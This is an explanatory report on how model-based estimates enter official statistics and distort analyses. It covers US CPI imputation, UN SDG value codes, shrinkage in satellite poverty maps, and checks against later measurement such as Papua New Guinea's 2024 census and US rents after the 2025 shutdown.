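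When a price is missing, BLS imputes it. BLS's *Imputation* (2025) defines home-cell imputation as estimating the missing price from collected prices of the same item in the same area. If the price of one loaf in Philadelphia is missing, BLS would estimate its price change from the prices of other loaves there. Different-cell imputation uses the same item in another area or a related item in the same area, according to a note in Apollo's *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025). BLS can also carry forward the previous price, as it did for the rents it did not collect in October 2025.

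The bureau began to rely more on different-cell imputation after it cut back collection to match its resources. BLS's *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025) explains that the bureau stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo and suspended an average of about 15 percent of the sample in the other 72 areas. If the bureau collects no bread prices in an area, the home cell has no prices to fill the gap, so any imputation has to draw on a different cell.

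Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reported that the different-cell share rose from 9 percent in February 2025 to 36 percent in August. This is a share of the imputed prices in the survey of goods and services. It leaves out rents, and it is not a share of all the prices in the index. To get that, one needs to know how many prices the bureau imputed:

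different-cell share of all prices = imputed share of all prices × different-cell share of imputed prices

The bureau does not disclose the total number of imputations (Boyle, 2025, *The Case Of The Missing Prices*). Omair Sharif, an inflation analyst, estimated from the announced cuts that the bureau was imputing about 19 percent of prices, up from 5.1 percent at the end of 2022 (Deep News, 2025, *Growing Concerns as U.S. CPI "Estimation Ratio" Surges to 36%*). By that estimate, different-cell imputations made up about 7 percent of all prices in August 2025 (0.19 × 0.36).

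The share has stayed high since. BLS's *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* (2026) reports 34 percent for November 2025 and between 37 and 40 percent for every month from December 2025 to October 2026, when it was 38 percent. In 2025 the bureau described the collection cuts as temporary.

The cuts may have little effect on the national inflation rate. BLS recalculated past indexes without the samples from Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo. From January 2019 to May 2025, the recalculated 12-month inflation rate matched the published one in 52 of 77 months, was a tenth of a percentage point higher in 14 and a tenth lower in 11. But this simulation covered only the three cities, and BLS did not measure the effect of the cuts on indexes for individual items or regions, which are more exposed because they average over fewer prices.

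Alan Detmeister, an economist at the bank UBS, told clients that the overall quality of the index was falling. According to Deep News, he was less worried about the imputation than about the long decline in the number of prices collected, which makes the index more volatile.

### The case for publishing estimates

The best argument for estimates is that leaving a gap also involves an assumption. If Burkina Faso had published a national total without the areas enumerators missed, it would in effect have counted those areas as empty. When an agency states its model, other people can at least examine the assumption.

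Estimates can also be faster and more detailed. The first modelled Canadian yields appeared 11 weeks before the November survey results, giving grain handlers and railways more time to plan. In Manitoba, the insurance-based model let the office publish yields for less common crops, for which the survey had not produced publishable figures.

Tight budgets are another reason to use models. Siu-Ming Tam, a statistician who worked on the Australian Bureau of Statistics' methods, writes in *Verify and Protect Before You Trust* (2026) that governments used to hold survey budgets flat but are now cutting them, while users ask for ever finer detail. A model can also make a survey smaller without replacing it. Tam tested a sampling design that uses a statistical model to choose how many people to interview. On an artificial population, it met its precision targets with a sample 80 percent smaller.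 On Australian census records, the reduction was 90 percent, with national estimates accurate to well under 1 percent. Tam warns that any other survey would need its own test before anyone relied on such reductions.

These arguments are most convincing where measurement is impossible, as in parts of Burkina Faso. They are also fairly convincing for Canada's mid-season yields, since the model performed about as well as the farmers' forecasts and the November survey corrects it within months. They are less convincing for the US price index. The bureau turned to prices from other cells because it could no longer afford to collect enough local ones, and nobody goes back later to find a missing price, such as that of a loaf in Buffalo.

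### What users see

Canada's August 2025 release is clearly labelled, with "model-based" in the title and a note on the method at the end. Yet in one heading farmers "anticipate harvesting more barley and more oats", and in the next sentence they "expect to produce" 1.0 percent more barley. The yields behind those forecasts came from the model. The wording may be left over from years when the office surveyed farmers mid-season. Anyone who quotes only the sentence about what farmers expect will present a model estimate as a survey result.

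Users of the US index get less information. They can look up how the bureau imputed missing prices, but Boyle notes that it does not disclose which ones it imputed. It withholds an index unless cells with at least one collected price make up more than half of the index's weight, so a cell with one collected price and nine imputed ones counts as fully measured. Britain's Office for National Statistics and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publish indexes with more than half their weight imputed, but flag them. In December 2025 the US bureau also stopped publishing figures on whether its staff gathered prices in person, by phone or online, according to BLS's *Collection modes*.

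A correct figure can mislead when its denominator is missing. Mori (2025) wrote in *Why Smart Investors No Longer Trust US CPI* that more than a third of the August index relied on estimated prices, nearly twice Sharif's figure for all imputed prices. The title of Apollo's chart refers to the share of alternate estimation "in the CPI", which can be misread in the same way.

The United Nations labels individual values. Its database for the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals that member states set for 2030, has a column called Nature, with a code for each value. These are the main ones:

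| Code | What it means |
|---|---|
| C | The country produced and published the value. |
| CA | The country produced the value, and an international agency adjusted it to make it comparable with others. |
| E | An agency estimated the value from national data on the same quantity, for example to fill a missing year. |
| M | An agency modelled the value from other covariates because it had no data on the quantity itself. |
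| G | An agency compiled the value from country data for global monitoring, and no country publishes an equivalent. |

The codes show who produced a value more reliably than how it was produced. If a government reports a modelled population figure as its own, the value counts as country data. When an agency uses a model to fill in the missing years between two surveys, those values are marked E. Counting only the values marked M would therefore understate how much of the database comes from models.

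A single figure for the share of modelled data points in the whole database would be hard to interpret, because one modelled rate with 20 breakdowns would count for more than a measured rate with none. *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a review by the UN's expert group on the indicators (IAEG-SDGs), reports that the database grew from 330,000 data points in 2016 to more than 3 million in 2025, and that breakdowns by sex, age and disability expanded. Users learn more by checking the codes for the indicator and country they care about. The review recommends that countries get a systematic chance to validate figures about them, and that statistical offices be open about methods and limitations.

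The codes help only while they stay attached to the values. Suppose the database gives a country's child malnutrition rate as 40 percent in 2010, 33 percent in 2015 and 27 percent in 2020, with the first value marked C and the other two M. An analyst downloads the table and keeps only the columns for country, year and value. A chart of this file shows a smooth fall of 13 percentage points, although the only country figure is from 2010. Malnutrition might really have fallen, but the fall in the chart comes from changes in the model's covariates, such as national income.

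A chat assistant that answers questions from the file would have the same problem. If somebody asks whether malnutrition fell, it can report the three values correctly, but nothing in the file would show that two came from a model. Even if the assistant had the full table, a short reply could easily omit the code. To prevent this, a publisher could put the code in the same field as the number or give modelled values their own column, so that users would have to choose deliberately to mix modelled and measured values.

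### What the UNECE framework asks for

Tam lists the six principles of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) framework on responsible AI for official statistics: ethical purpose and public good; accountability; transparency and explainability; fairness and non-discrimination; privacy and security; and validity and robustness. They apply to every use of AI in a statistical office, including public chatbots and the automatic coding of survey answers. Transparency is the most relevant to labels, while validity and robustness concern how good the estimates are.

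Because the framework covers so much, it stays general and does not specify how to decide whether a particular method is valid enough to use. Tam proposes a procedure for methods that an AI assistant helped to program. A statistician sets the accuracy targets before testing begins, the assistant writes and runs the code, and an auditor checks the output against something the assistant did not produce, such as real survey data or a hand calculation. Tam considers a second session of the same AI system a weak auditor because it is likely to miss the same errors as the first.

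In 2014 Tam wrote that the Australian office seldom used model-based methods in collecting and processing data, partly because staff worried about wrong assumptions and partly because building and testing models took so much work. An AI assistant reduces that work, which could speed up the spread of model estimates, but the worry about wrong assumptions remains.

A framework for AI may also exclude some of the figures that most need a label, because they come from simple rules. Examples are different-cell imputation and Canada's three-year average for its smaller crop-growing provinces. Users have as much reason to know about these estimates as about those from a neural network.

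## What errors do predicted values carry into analyses and decisions?

A model's R-squared shows how strongly its predictions shrink towards the average and, under simple assumptions, how far this shrinkage distorts a poverty rate or the estimated effect of a policy. Other errors are harder to foresee because they vary with the thing under study, such as distance from a road.

### Shrinkage

Training a model to minimise squared error pushes its prediction for each village towards the average wealth score of all villages with the same covariates. If two villages look identical in satellite images but have wealth scores of 20 and 40, the best single prediction for both is 30, so the predictions vary less than the true scores.

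To see by how much, write a village's true wealth as y = ŷ + e, where ŷ is the prediction and e is the error. Suppose the model is calibrated, meaning that villages with a predicted score of 30 really do average 30, and likewise for every other score. The errors are then uncorrelated with the predictions, and the variances add up:

Var(y) = Var(ŷ) + Var(e)

For a calibrated model, R-squared equals Var(ŷ)/Var(y), so

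SD(ŷ) = √R² × SD(y)

With an R-squared of 0.6, the standard deviation of the predictions is √0.6 = 0.77 of the true one.

Now suppose that wealth follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that 10 percent of villages are poor. The poverty line is then at −1.28. That is 1.28/0.77 = 1.65 of the predictions' own standard deviations below the average, and only 4.9 percent of a bell curve lies that far down. Anyone who counts poor villages on the map will get a poverty rate of about 5 percent. In general, a true rate p becomes

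Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √R²)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p below it.

| True poverty rate | Rate on a map with R² = 0.4 | Rate on a map with R² = 0.6 | Rate on a map with R² = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| 20% | 9% | 14% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 91% | 86% | 83% |
| 90% | 98% | 95% | 93% |

When the poverty rate is above 50 percent, the error changes sign. The poverty line is then above the average, and too few predictions reach it, so the map shows some well-off villages as poor.

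Predicted values can also distort comparisons between regions. Suppose 10 percent of villages are poor in one region and 20 percent in another of equal size, and the model gets each region's average wealth right but has an R-squared of 0.6 within each. A government that divides money in proportion to the number of poor villages should give the second region twice as much as the first. If it used the model's predicted rates of 4.9 and 13.9 percent, it would give the second region 2.8 times as much.

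Ru and colleagues found that models used to map welfare in East Africa overestimated it in poor and rural areas and underestimated it in wealthier, urban ones. Shrinkage would produce errors in those directions, though it may not be the only cause.

Small area estimation avoids this error in the poverty rate by adding random draws to the predictions to simulate the variation in wealth that the model misses. In the example above, the predictions have a variance of 0.6 and the draws 0.4, so the total variance is 1 again and 10 percent of the values fall below the line. But the original predictions are better for finding poor villages, because each simulated value contains both the model's error and an unrelated random draw, which doubles the error variance to 0.8 and cuts R-squared to 0.2.

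### Weakened effects

Shrinkage also makes policies look less effective. If one group of villages is truly richer than another by one unit, their predictions differ on average by only

Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(y) = Var(ŷ) / Var(y) = R²

When a least-squares regression predicts village wealth with an R-squared of 0.6, a one-unit difference in true wealth corresponds to an average difference of 0.6 units in predicted wealth. This is smaller than the ratio of the standard deviations of predicted and true wealth, which is 0.77, because some of the spread in the predictions comes from covariates that differ between equally wealthy villages.

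Suppose a cash programme raises wealth by 0.10 in randomly chosen villages. If the gain affects roofs, lights and other covariates just as any other difference in wealth does, the map will show a gain of about 0.06. It may show no gain if families spend the money on school fees, which a satellite can't detect. A programme that puts up street lights could raise predicted wealth without making anyone richer.

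Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, prove a more general version. They assume that the programme affects the satellite data only through the outcome, and that a given outcome looks the same in the satellite data for the study area as in the data used for training. Under these assumptions, the effect on the predictions is κ times the true effect, where κ ranges from zero to one and equals one only if the predictions are perfect.

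With a yes-or-no outcome, κ is the gap between the model's average score for "yes" cases and its average score for "no" cases. A model might score fields for signs of burning, giving burned fields 0.8 on average and unburned fields 0.3. If a programme prevents burning on 10 of every 100 fields, the average score falls by 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, and an analyst would conclude that it prevented burning on only five. In this simple case, the remedy proposed by Rambachan and colleagues amounts to dividing the fall in the average score by the gap of 0.5. Researchers can learn the gap from data collected elsewhere, as long as the method's two assumptions hold.

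The problem is common in economics. Rambachan and colleagues surveyed general-interest economics journals from 2015 to 2024 and found that half the papers with satellite-based or similar outcomes trained a predictor on one sample and then compared average predictions in another. This comparison can mislead even when the predictor is very accurate. In simulations based on forests in Uganda, the predictor ranked a forested cell above an unforested one 97 percent of the time, but the 95 percent intervals for the effect contained the true value as rarely as 25 percent of the time.

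They also reanalysed a trial in Punjab that paid farmers not to burn crop residue, and estimated that comparing average predictions understates the effect by 47 percent. Nobody can check this directly, because surveyors could not time their visits to catch each farmer's burning. Researchers had measured poverty in another Indian trial, which tested biometric payment cards, and the corrected satellite estimates came close to the measured effects. This is a weak test, because the intervals were wide enough to include no effect.

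When κ differs between groups, the estimated average effect can have the wrong sign. Suppose a programme raises wealth by 0.10 in rural villages, where κ is 0.3, and lowers it by 0.06 in an equal number of urban neighbourhoods, where κ is 0.8. The true average effect is +0.02. The effects estimated from the map are +0.03 and −0.048, which average to about −0.01.

### One map for many studies

In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) looked for a correction that would let many research teams use the same map without collecting new measurements, an idea they call "one map, many trials". Their data rated the wealth of about 69,000 surveyed villages and neighbourhoods in Africa on a scale from 0 to 100. They trained a neural network on satellite images of three-fifths of these places, used another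 fifth to measure the shrinkage, and tested the corrections on the rest.

The wealth predictions had an R-squared between 0.74 and 0.76. A regression of predicted wealth on true wealth had a slope of 0.79, slightly above R-squared, so a true difference of 10 points appeared on average as a difference of 7.9 points in the predictions.

The simpler of their two corrections fits a straight line, ŷ = ky + m, to the places set aside for this purpose and then inverts it:

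corrected value = (ŷ − m) / k

With k = 0.6, this turns the effect of 0.06 back into 0.10. The other correction builds on Tweedie's formula, a result about recovering a value from a noisy version of it:

corrected value = (ŷ + σ² × d log p(ŷ)/dŷ) / k

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and p(ŷ) is the density of the predictions. The formula uses one density for places with the programme and another for places without it. The derivative is large where the density changes quickly, so the size of the adjustment depends on where a prediction falls.

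Pettersson and colleagues tested both corrections in a simulation with 51 true effects between −2 and 2 and a predictor with an R-squared of about 0.5. They regressed the estimated effects on the true ones, so a slope of 1 would mean no shrinkage. The slope was 0.535 without correction, 1.008 with the linear correction and 0.995 with Tweedie's.

The published formula does not explain the Tweedie result. The derivative of the log density averages to zero within each group, so it cannot change the difference between group averages. Only dividing by k can change that difference, and the researchers set k to 1 in their experiments. An appendix indicates that they estimated the density from the training data rather than separately for each group, so the version they tested seems to have differed from the formula. The linear correction works as derived.

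The real-data test used 29 combinations of funder and sector, such as World Bank-funded health projects. For each, the researchers compared villages in districts that received a project with villages elsewhere, once using surveyed wealth and once using predictions. The slope relating the two sets of estimates was 0.958 without correction and 0.998 with Tweedie's correction, which also reduced the average error from 0.69 to 0.57 points.

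These comparisons do not estimate what aid achieved, because funders do not choose districts at random. Districts with Chinese transport projects were 20 points wealthier than the others, and much of that gap probably existed before the projects. The test shows that the map reproduces differences between places, but it provides less evidence about whether the map would detect a change caused by a project.

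The slope was 0.79 between individual villages but 0.958 in the aid comparisons, which suggests that a map has no single shrinkage factor. Dividing the estimated differences in the aid comparisons by 0.79 would raise their slope to about 1.21, making the differences about a fifth too large. The factor of 0.79 may also be too close to 1 for remote places, because the researchers split the villages at random, which Algama and colleagues warn can overstate accuracy in new areas.

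A correction that works for estimating effects can distort poverty rates. In the earlier example, dividing the predictions by 0.6 raises their standard deviation from 0.77 to 1.29, above the true value of 1. A true poverty rate of 10 percent would then appear as 16 percent, compared with 5 percent on the original map.

Pettersson and colleagues also tried changing how the model is trained, using a method by Ratledge and colleagues that penalises the model if its predictions for any fifth of the wealth distribution are far off on average. On the African data this raised the slope to 0.99 but lowered R-squared to between 0.67 and 0.70, and in the simulation the slope reached only 0.641. None of these methods removes errors other than shrinkage, and the researchers warn users not to treat corrected predictions as fully unbiased.

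### Errors that depend on the variable under study

Shrinkage weakens a real effect, but other errors can create an effect where there is none. Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, use the example of roads and forests. If X is the variable under study, here roads, and ν = ŷ − y is the prediction error, a regression of predicted forest cover on X gives on average

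β + Cov(u, X)/Var(X) + Cov(ν, X)/Var(X)

The true effect is β. The second term is the usual bias from other influences on forests, u, that are correlated with roads, and the third comes from the map.

When X records only whether a place is near a road or far from one, the third term equals the average error near roads minus the average error far from them. If a map overestimates forest cover by three percentage points far from roads and underestimates it by two points near them, it will show five points less forest near roads even if roads have no effect.

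Such a pattern can arise unintentionally. Satellites view the ground from directly above and tend to overestimate tree cover on steep slopes, which builders tend to avoid. Sanford and colleagues simulated this with satellite data and forest labels from West Africa. They assigned forest cover at random, so that roads had no effect, but made the images greener where roads were less likely. Using a standard model, they still found significantly less forest near roads.

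They then trained a model against an adversary, a second model that predicts from the first model's errors whether a place is near a road. The main model is penalized when the adversary predicts correctly, so training pushes it toward errors that contain little information about roads. This brought the estimates back to around zero, even though the model was never given the variable that caused the problem. A simpler correction is to measure the third term in places with ground truth and subtract it. This worked as well in the simulation, and better when labels were scarce.

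In a test with real forest cover and roads, the standard model exaggerated the difference in forest cover between places near and far from roads. Both corrections recovered the true difference, and the adversarial estimates were more precise. But single training runs are unstable, and the researchers report that a standard model, or the hand-labelled points alone, sometimes does better. The method also requires specifying the variable being studied, so it can't produce one map for every purpose.

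The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, ran regressions for US house prices and forest cover with mapped values, then again with true values for the same places. The coefficients from the maps were off by −18.9 to +64.3 percent.

Lu and colleagues also simulated errors in a population map used as an explanatory variable for forest cover. Random noise that lowered the map's R-squared to 0.68 cut the population coefficient roughly in half. A map that compressed high values had an R-squared of 0.92 but nearly doubled the coefficient. Random noise in forest cover, the outcome, caused no bias. Shrinkage in an outcome causes bias because, unlike random noise, it depends on the true value.

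### Findings that the model built in

Researchers often look for factors associated with poverty or disease by comparing published estimates with data on income, schooling or health care. If the modellers used one of those variables as a covariate, the model itself produced part of the association.

Girum and Wasie (2017), in *Correlates of maternal mortality in developing countries*, studied 82 low-income and lower-middle-income countries. They took maternal mortality from UN agency estimates and explain in their methods section how the agencies made them. The agencies used registered deaths for 62 countries with relatively complete death registration, and for the others a regression model with three covariates: national income per person, the fertility rate, and the share of births with a skilled attendant. Girum and Wasie report that maternal mortality correlates with income per person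 (−0.59), fertility (0.72) and skilled attendance (−0.78).

The correlations may well be real, since the agencies' model learned from surveys, censuses and death records. But where a country had no data on maternal deaths, its figure was a function of the covariates, and plotting it against income only recovers part of the formula. Counting such a country as an independent observation overstates the evidence. The correlation itself also tends to come out too high. In a linear model that includes covariate x, the predictions have the same covariance with x as the true values do, but a smaller standard deviation, so

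Corr(ŷ, x) = Corr(y, x) / √R²

With an R-squared of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.50 between the outcome and a variable in the model becomes 0.65. The effect is different for variables outside the model, such as adult literacy. Literacy tends to rise with income, so its correlation of −0.47 with maternal mortality may partly reflect the model's income term. The modelled figures omit any influence of literacy that is unrelated to the model's three covariates.

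*Maternal mortality*, a study of 179 countries, used the same kind of UN estimates for 2010. According to the study, the UN report sorted countries into those with relatively complete registration, those with other data and those with no national data on maternal deaths. Anyone using such figures can repeat the analysis with only the first group and check whether the relationship still holds. But these are mostly richer countries, so users may learn little about the poorest ones from this check.

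Circularity can also affect the evaluation of health programmes. According to *Distribution of malaria exposure in endemic countries in Africa*, earlier methods for estimating the burden of malaria applied assumptions about how well interventions work, "leading to circular reasoning". If a model assumes that bednets prevent half of cases among users, its estimates will fall wherever a government hands out nets. A study that uses those estimates to test whether bednets work will find the assumed effect.

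### What uncertainty intervals cover

*Beyond Point Predictions* shows how uncertain the estimates in a satellite wealth map can be. The model had an R-squared of 0.75, close to the best in the literature, but its median 90 percent interval was 28.7 points wide on a 0-to-100 wealth scale. Centred on the average score, an interval of that width would run from 18.1 to 46.8. Homes at the low end have basic floors and few durable goods, while those at the high end have a television and a refrigerator.

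This width is about what the R-squared implies. Wealth in these surveys has a standard deviation of about 19 points, so an R-squared of 0.75 leaves a typical error of 19 × √0.25 = 9.5 points. A 90 percent interval extends 1.645 times that far on each side, so it is about 31 points wide. Other maps with similar accuracy must have similar uncertainty, even if their makers don't publish it.

The researchers obtained the intervals through conformal prediction. They checked the model's low and high predictions against the true values in surveyed neighbourhoods that it had not trained on, then widened all the intervals by the margin needed for 90 percent of them to contain the true value. This works for any model, but only if the surveyed neighbourhoods are representative of those where people will use the map, which may not be the case if the survey is old. The guarantee also holds only on average.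 If four-fifths of all places were rural, and intervals contained the truth in 95 percent of rural villages but only 70 percent of urban neighbourhoods, the overall figure would still be 90 percent.

Other intervals leave out sources of error. *Estimating national-level measles case–fatality ratios in low-income and middle-income countries*, which models the share of measles patients who die, acknowledges that its intervals omit uncertainty from the covariates and the choice of model. Sanford and colleagues point out that retraining a neural network from a different random start changes the estimated effect, and that most studies ignore this.

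Systematic error is the most serious omission when the sample is large. In the earlier example, the programme raises wealth by 0.10 but the map shows a rise of 0.06. With 400 villages, half of them in the programme, a conventional 95 percent interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.21 and include the true effect, but with 40,000 villages it would run from 0.045 to 0.075 and exclude it. Lu and colleagues found the same problem in maps covering tens of thousands of places, where the narrow intervals missed the true value for all but one coefficient.

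Users often omit uncertainty intervals even when they are available. AbouZahr, Boerma and Hogan (2017), in *Global estimates of country health indicators*, recall that the World Health Organization's statistical yearbook used to print doubtful figures in italics and leave blanks where it had no acceptable data. Its newer reports contain few italics or blanks. A child mortality rate for Canada, which registers nearly all deaths, can appear in the same form as one for Nigeria, where surveys give conflicting results.

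Without the interval around an estimate, a user can't tell which decisions are safe. *Poverty Mapping* notes that a map with a good overall fit may still be unreliable near an eligibility threshold. *Beyond Point Predictions* measured such errors with a poverty line of 20 points. When it used only the central estimate, it placed 20 percent of poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13 percent of the others below it. Those rates imply that about 35 percent of neighbourhoods were poor and that the map misclassified about one neighbourhood in six. The map's overall share of poor neighbourhoods would still be within about two percentage points of the true share, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

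AbouZahr and colleagues doubt that intervals help much in policy discussions, where people have to decide what to do next. *Beyond Point Predictions* turns intervals into decisions by classifying a neighbourhood as poor or not poor only if its whole interval lies on one side of the cutoff. By adjusting the intervals separately for poor and other neighbourhoods, the researchers held the error rate in each group to 5 percent and still classified 69 percent of neighbourhoods. They marked the other 31 percent as undecided, and a government could send surveyors there first.

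## What happened when measurement came back?

Enumerators sometimes reach a place after a model has estimated its figure, so the estimate can be compared with a measurement. Papua New Guinea held a census a year after publishing a modelled population, US officials returned to homes whose rents they had missed, and India ran a new consumption survey after a gap of eleven years. The new measurement removed the error only in the American case.

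### Papua New Guinea's population

In December 2022 the newspaper The Australian reported a leaked estimate that Papua New Guinea had 17 million people, compared with the government's figure of 9.4 million. The estimate came from a report for the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) that drew on satellite modelling, housing data and household surveys. According to The National's *Leaked report of PNG population an assumption, says Marape*, the higher figure would have lowered the calculated average income from 7,110 kina a year to 3,896. Prime Minister James Marape thought the true number was between 9 and 11 million. UNFPA's representative said the estimate had leaked before the government could review it.

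There were good reasons to doubt the figure of 17 million. The Lowy Institute pointed out that the 2000 census had counted 5.19 million people, so the population would have had to grow by 5.5 percent a year to reach it. According to Bradley Dare's *Mapping the Unseen*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, census officials objected that outside dense towns, structures that look like houses are a poor guide to where households live. Dare also writes that the government suppressed the report.

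In July 2023 the statistical office and the research group WorldPop published a population estimate of 11,781,559 for 2021. Neither WorldPop's release statement nor the later paper by Nnanatu and colleagues explains why this was about five million lower than the leaked estimate of 17 million. But both report that, of the several models the team tried, the one without a correction for houses hidden by trees gave higher totals in most provinces. In one part of the Middle Sepik, for example, a charity's bednet teams recorded 891 people where satellites had detected little settlement, according to a poster by Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues, *Small area population estimation from health intervention campaign surveys*. Without the correction, such places raise the model's estimates for villages in open country. An uncorrected model may have produced the 17 million, but this is a guess, because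 neither document describes the leaked version.

In 2024 enumerators counted 10,185,363 people, according to the National Statistical Office's *2024 National Population Census Final Figures* (2025). This count is 1.45 million below the lower bound of the 2021 estimate's 95 percent interval (11.64 to 12.03 million). The population grew between 2021 and 2024, so the gap for 2021 is wider. At the census growth rate of 2.6 percent a year, the count implies about 9.43 million people in 2021, and the estimate was 25 percent higher than that.

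The gap also differs between regions. The table compares the regional totals in the National Statistical Office's *National Population Estimate 2021* with the count, which is scaled back three years using each region's growth rate.

| Region | Estimate for 2021 (millions) | Count in 2024 (millions) | Count scaled back to 2021 (millions) | Estimate higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlands | 4.57 | 3.63 | 3.43 | 33% |
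| Islands | 1.76 | 1.48 | 1.38 | 28% |
| Momase | 3.04 | 2.75 | 2.52 | 21% |
| Southern | 2.41 | 2.32 | 2.09 | 15% |
| Whole country | 11.78 | 10.19 | 9.43 | 25% |

The bednet records are one possible cause. They supplied most of the model's labels, and families had a reason to report a few extra people because the bednet teams used the counts to decide how many nets each household should get. *Advances in small area population estimation* (Tatem, Boo and colleagues, 2026), a review by members of the same research group, lists duplicated households and inflated household sizes among the weaknesses of such records. The researchers' accuracy tests could not have detected such overcounting, because most of the held-out areas came from the same records. In 524 areas the researchers also had a listing by the statistical office, and neither source was consistently higher. This is some evidence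 against overcounting, but the listing covered towns, so it is weak evidence for villages.

Zambia's experience suggests that the problem extends beyond bednets and Papua New Guinea. Tatem and colleagues describe a comparison of modelled population estimates for 2019 with the country's 2022 census. The correlation was above 0.95 for both wards and districts, but the estimates tended to exceed the census count. The excess shrank substantially when the researchers compared only places where the census had recorded homes, so the model had probably assigned people to buildings where nobody lived.

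A much simpler method did better in Papua New Guinea. In *Estimating the population of Papua New Guinea in 2020*, Bourke and Allen (2023) applied growth rates from earlier periods between censuses to the 2000 census count and got 8.8 to 9.6 million for mid-2020. The 2024 count, scaled back to that year, is 9.2 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures depend on the same series of censuses. If every census misses the same share of people, a projection from one will match the next even though both are too low.

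The 2024 census had its own problems. Counting began on 16 June and was due to end on 30 June, but it went on until October, a delay the statistical office attributes to transport and communication difficulties. Over four months, enumerators could miss people who moved or count them twice. *Count me out* (Kabuni, 2024) reported that many enumerators were demanding their pay and that tablets costing 17.6 million kina had gone unused while teams wrote answers by hand. The census director's account, *The Papua New Guinea 2024 Population Census* (Kele, 2025), presents the tablets as an innovation of this census. Marape nevertheless called the census "the quickest, most efficient, and most cost-effective Census in the country's history", according to NBC PNG's *Marape calls for family planning as PNG population hits 10 million* (2025). The office's tables give no error range for the count.

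Still, with growth of 2.6 percent a year, the estimated 11.78 million people in 2021 would have become 12.7 million by 2024, and enumerators would have had to miss one person in five for the estimate to be right. The enumerators visited 30,419 census units, and the modellers' map had 32,100. Even if the office skipped the other 1,681 units entirely, and each held the average of 335 people, that would add only about 560,000 people. The model very probably overestimated the population, but the size of the error is less certain.

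By the time of the census, other official figures already depended on the estimate. UNFPA and the statistical office had used it as the starting point for projections that put the population at 20 million by 2045. In *10 million Population confirmed for Papua New Guinea* (2025), UNFPA welcomed the census result but did not mention the 11.78 million estimate.

### Rents in the United States

The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and nobody collected October's rents for the consumer price index. BLS divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys one panel a month, so that each comes up twice a year. The homes surveyed in January come up again in July, and those surveyed in April come up again in October. Each time, BLS compares the panel's rents with those of six months earlier and takes the sixth root to get an average monthly change:

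Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁ × (Rₜ / Rₜ₋₆)^(1/6)

I is the rent index, and R is the panel's total rent, weighted and adjusted for the ageing of the homes. If a panel's rents rise 3 percent in six months, the index rises 0.49 percent that month.

When a rent is missing, the bureau's software first looks for rent changes in similar homes that month. In October there were none, so it used the last rent collected, from April. The ratio was then exactly 1, so the index stayed at its September level of 438.212.

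The Bureau of Labor Statistics knew that rents had probably risen. It explains in *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* that an untested, last-minute method could have looked like manipulation, and that a formal change would have required a period of public comment. The bureau would also have had to rewrite the software, which would have delayed later releases.

In May 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a study of what the index would have been with other estimates for October. One method, the backcast, applied November's change to October. The interpolation used the average of the September and November changes, and the forecast used the average change in the same panel since April 2021. The categorical-average method randomly assigned each home a rise, a fall or no change based on its history, and was run with and without an adjustment for ageing.

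| Treatment of October 2025 | Index, October 2025 | Index, March 2026 | Index, April 2026 | 12-month change, March | 12-month change, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April rents carried forward (published) | 438.212 | 442.864 | 445.029 | 2.56% | 2.79% |
| Backcast | 439.275 | 443.944 | 445.101 | 2.81% | 2.81% |
| Interpolation | 439.361 | 444.030 | 445.063 | 2.83% | 2.80% |
| Forecast | 440.133 | 444.805 | 445.021 | 3.01% | 2.79% |
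| Categorical averages, no age adjustment | 440.353 | 445.029 | 445.050 | 3.06% | 2.79% |
| Categorical averages, age adjustment | 440.536 | 445.213 | 445.051 | 3.11% | 2.79% |

From October to March, annual rent inflation was 0.25 to 0.55 percentage points lower in the published index than in the alternatives. In April, when BLS returned to the homes it had missed, all six versions of the index were within 0.08 index points of each other. The index for owner-occupied homes, which BLS calculates from the same rents, followed the same pattern.

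The formula explains why. Call the guess for October G. It enters the index twice, in October as the new rent and in April as the old one:

(G / R_Apr 2025)^(1/6) × (R_Apr 2026 / G)^(1/6) = (R_Apr 2026 / R_Apr 2025)^(1/6)

The guessed October rent, G, cancels out of the total change. Suppose a home rented for $1,000 in April 2025, $1,020 in October and $1,040 the following April. With the true October rent, the index would rise by 0.33 percent in October and 0.32 percent in April. Carrying the $1,000 forward to October gives no increase that month and 0.66 percent in April, for the same total. Even a guess of $10,000 would have cancelled out, though the inflation figures would have been badly wrong for six months. The small differences that remained in April came from routine changes to the sample, the weights and the age adjustments.

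BLS also carried forward September's prices for most goods and services. It collected new prices in November, so by the same arithmetic the resulting errors lasted only a month.

The new rents corrected the level of the index in April 2026 but not in earlier months. The published index rose by 0.49 percent that month, nearly twice as much as in the backcast, because the increase included the rise missing from October. Nobody knows what the homes actually cost in October. The published levels for November 2025 to March 2026 are too low. Unless BLS revises them, annual rent inflation from November 2026 to March 2027 will be too high by roughly as much as it was too low the year before, because it compares each month with the same month a year earlier.

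### India's poverty rate

India's official poverty figures come from a national survey of household consumption. After the 2011–12 survey, the government released no results until the 2022–23 survey. It withheld a 2017–18 survey, citing concerns about data quality. Leaked results showed real consumption falling 3.7 percent in six years, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Great Indian Poverty Debate, 2.0*.

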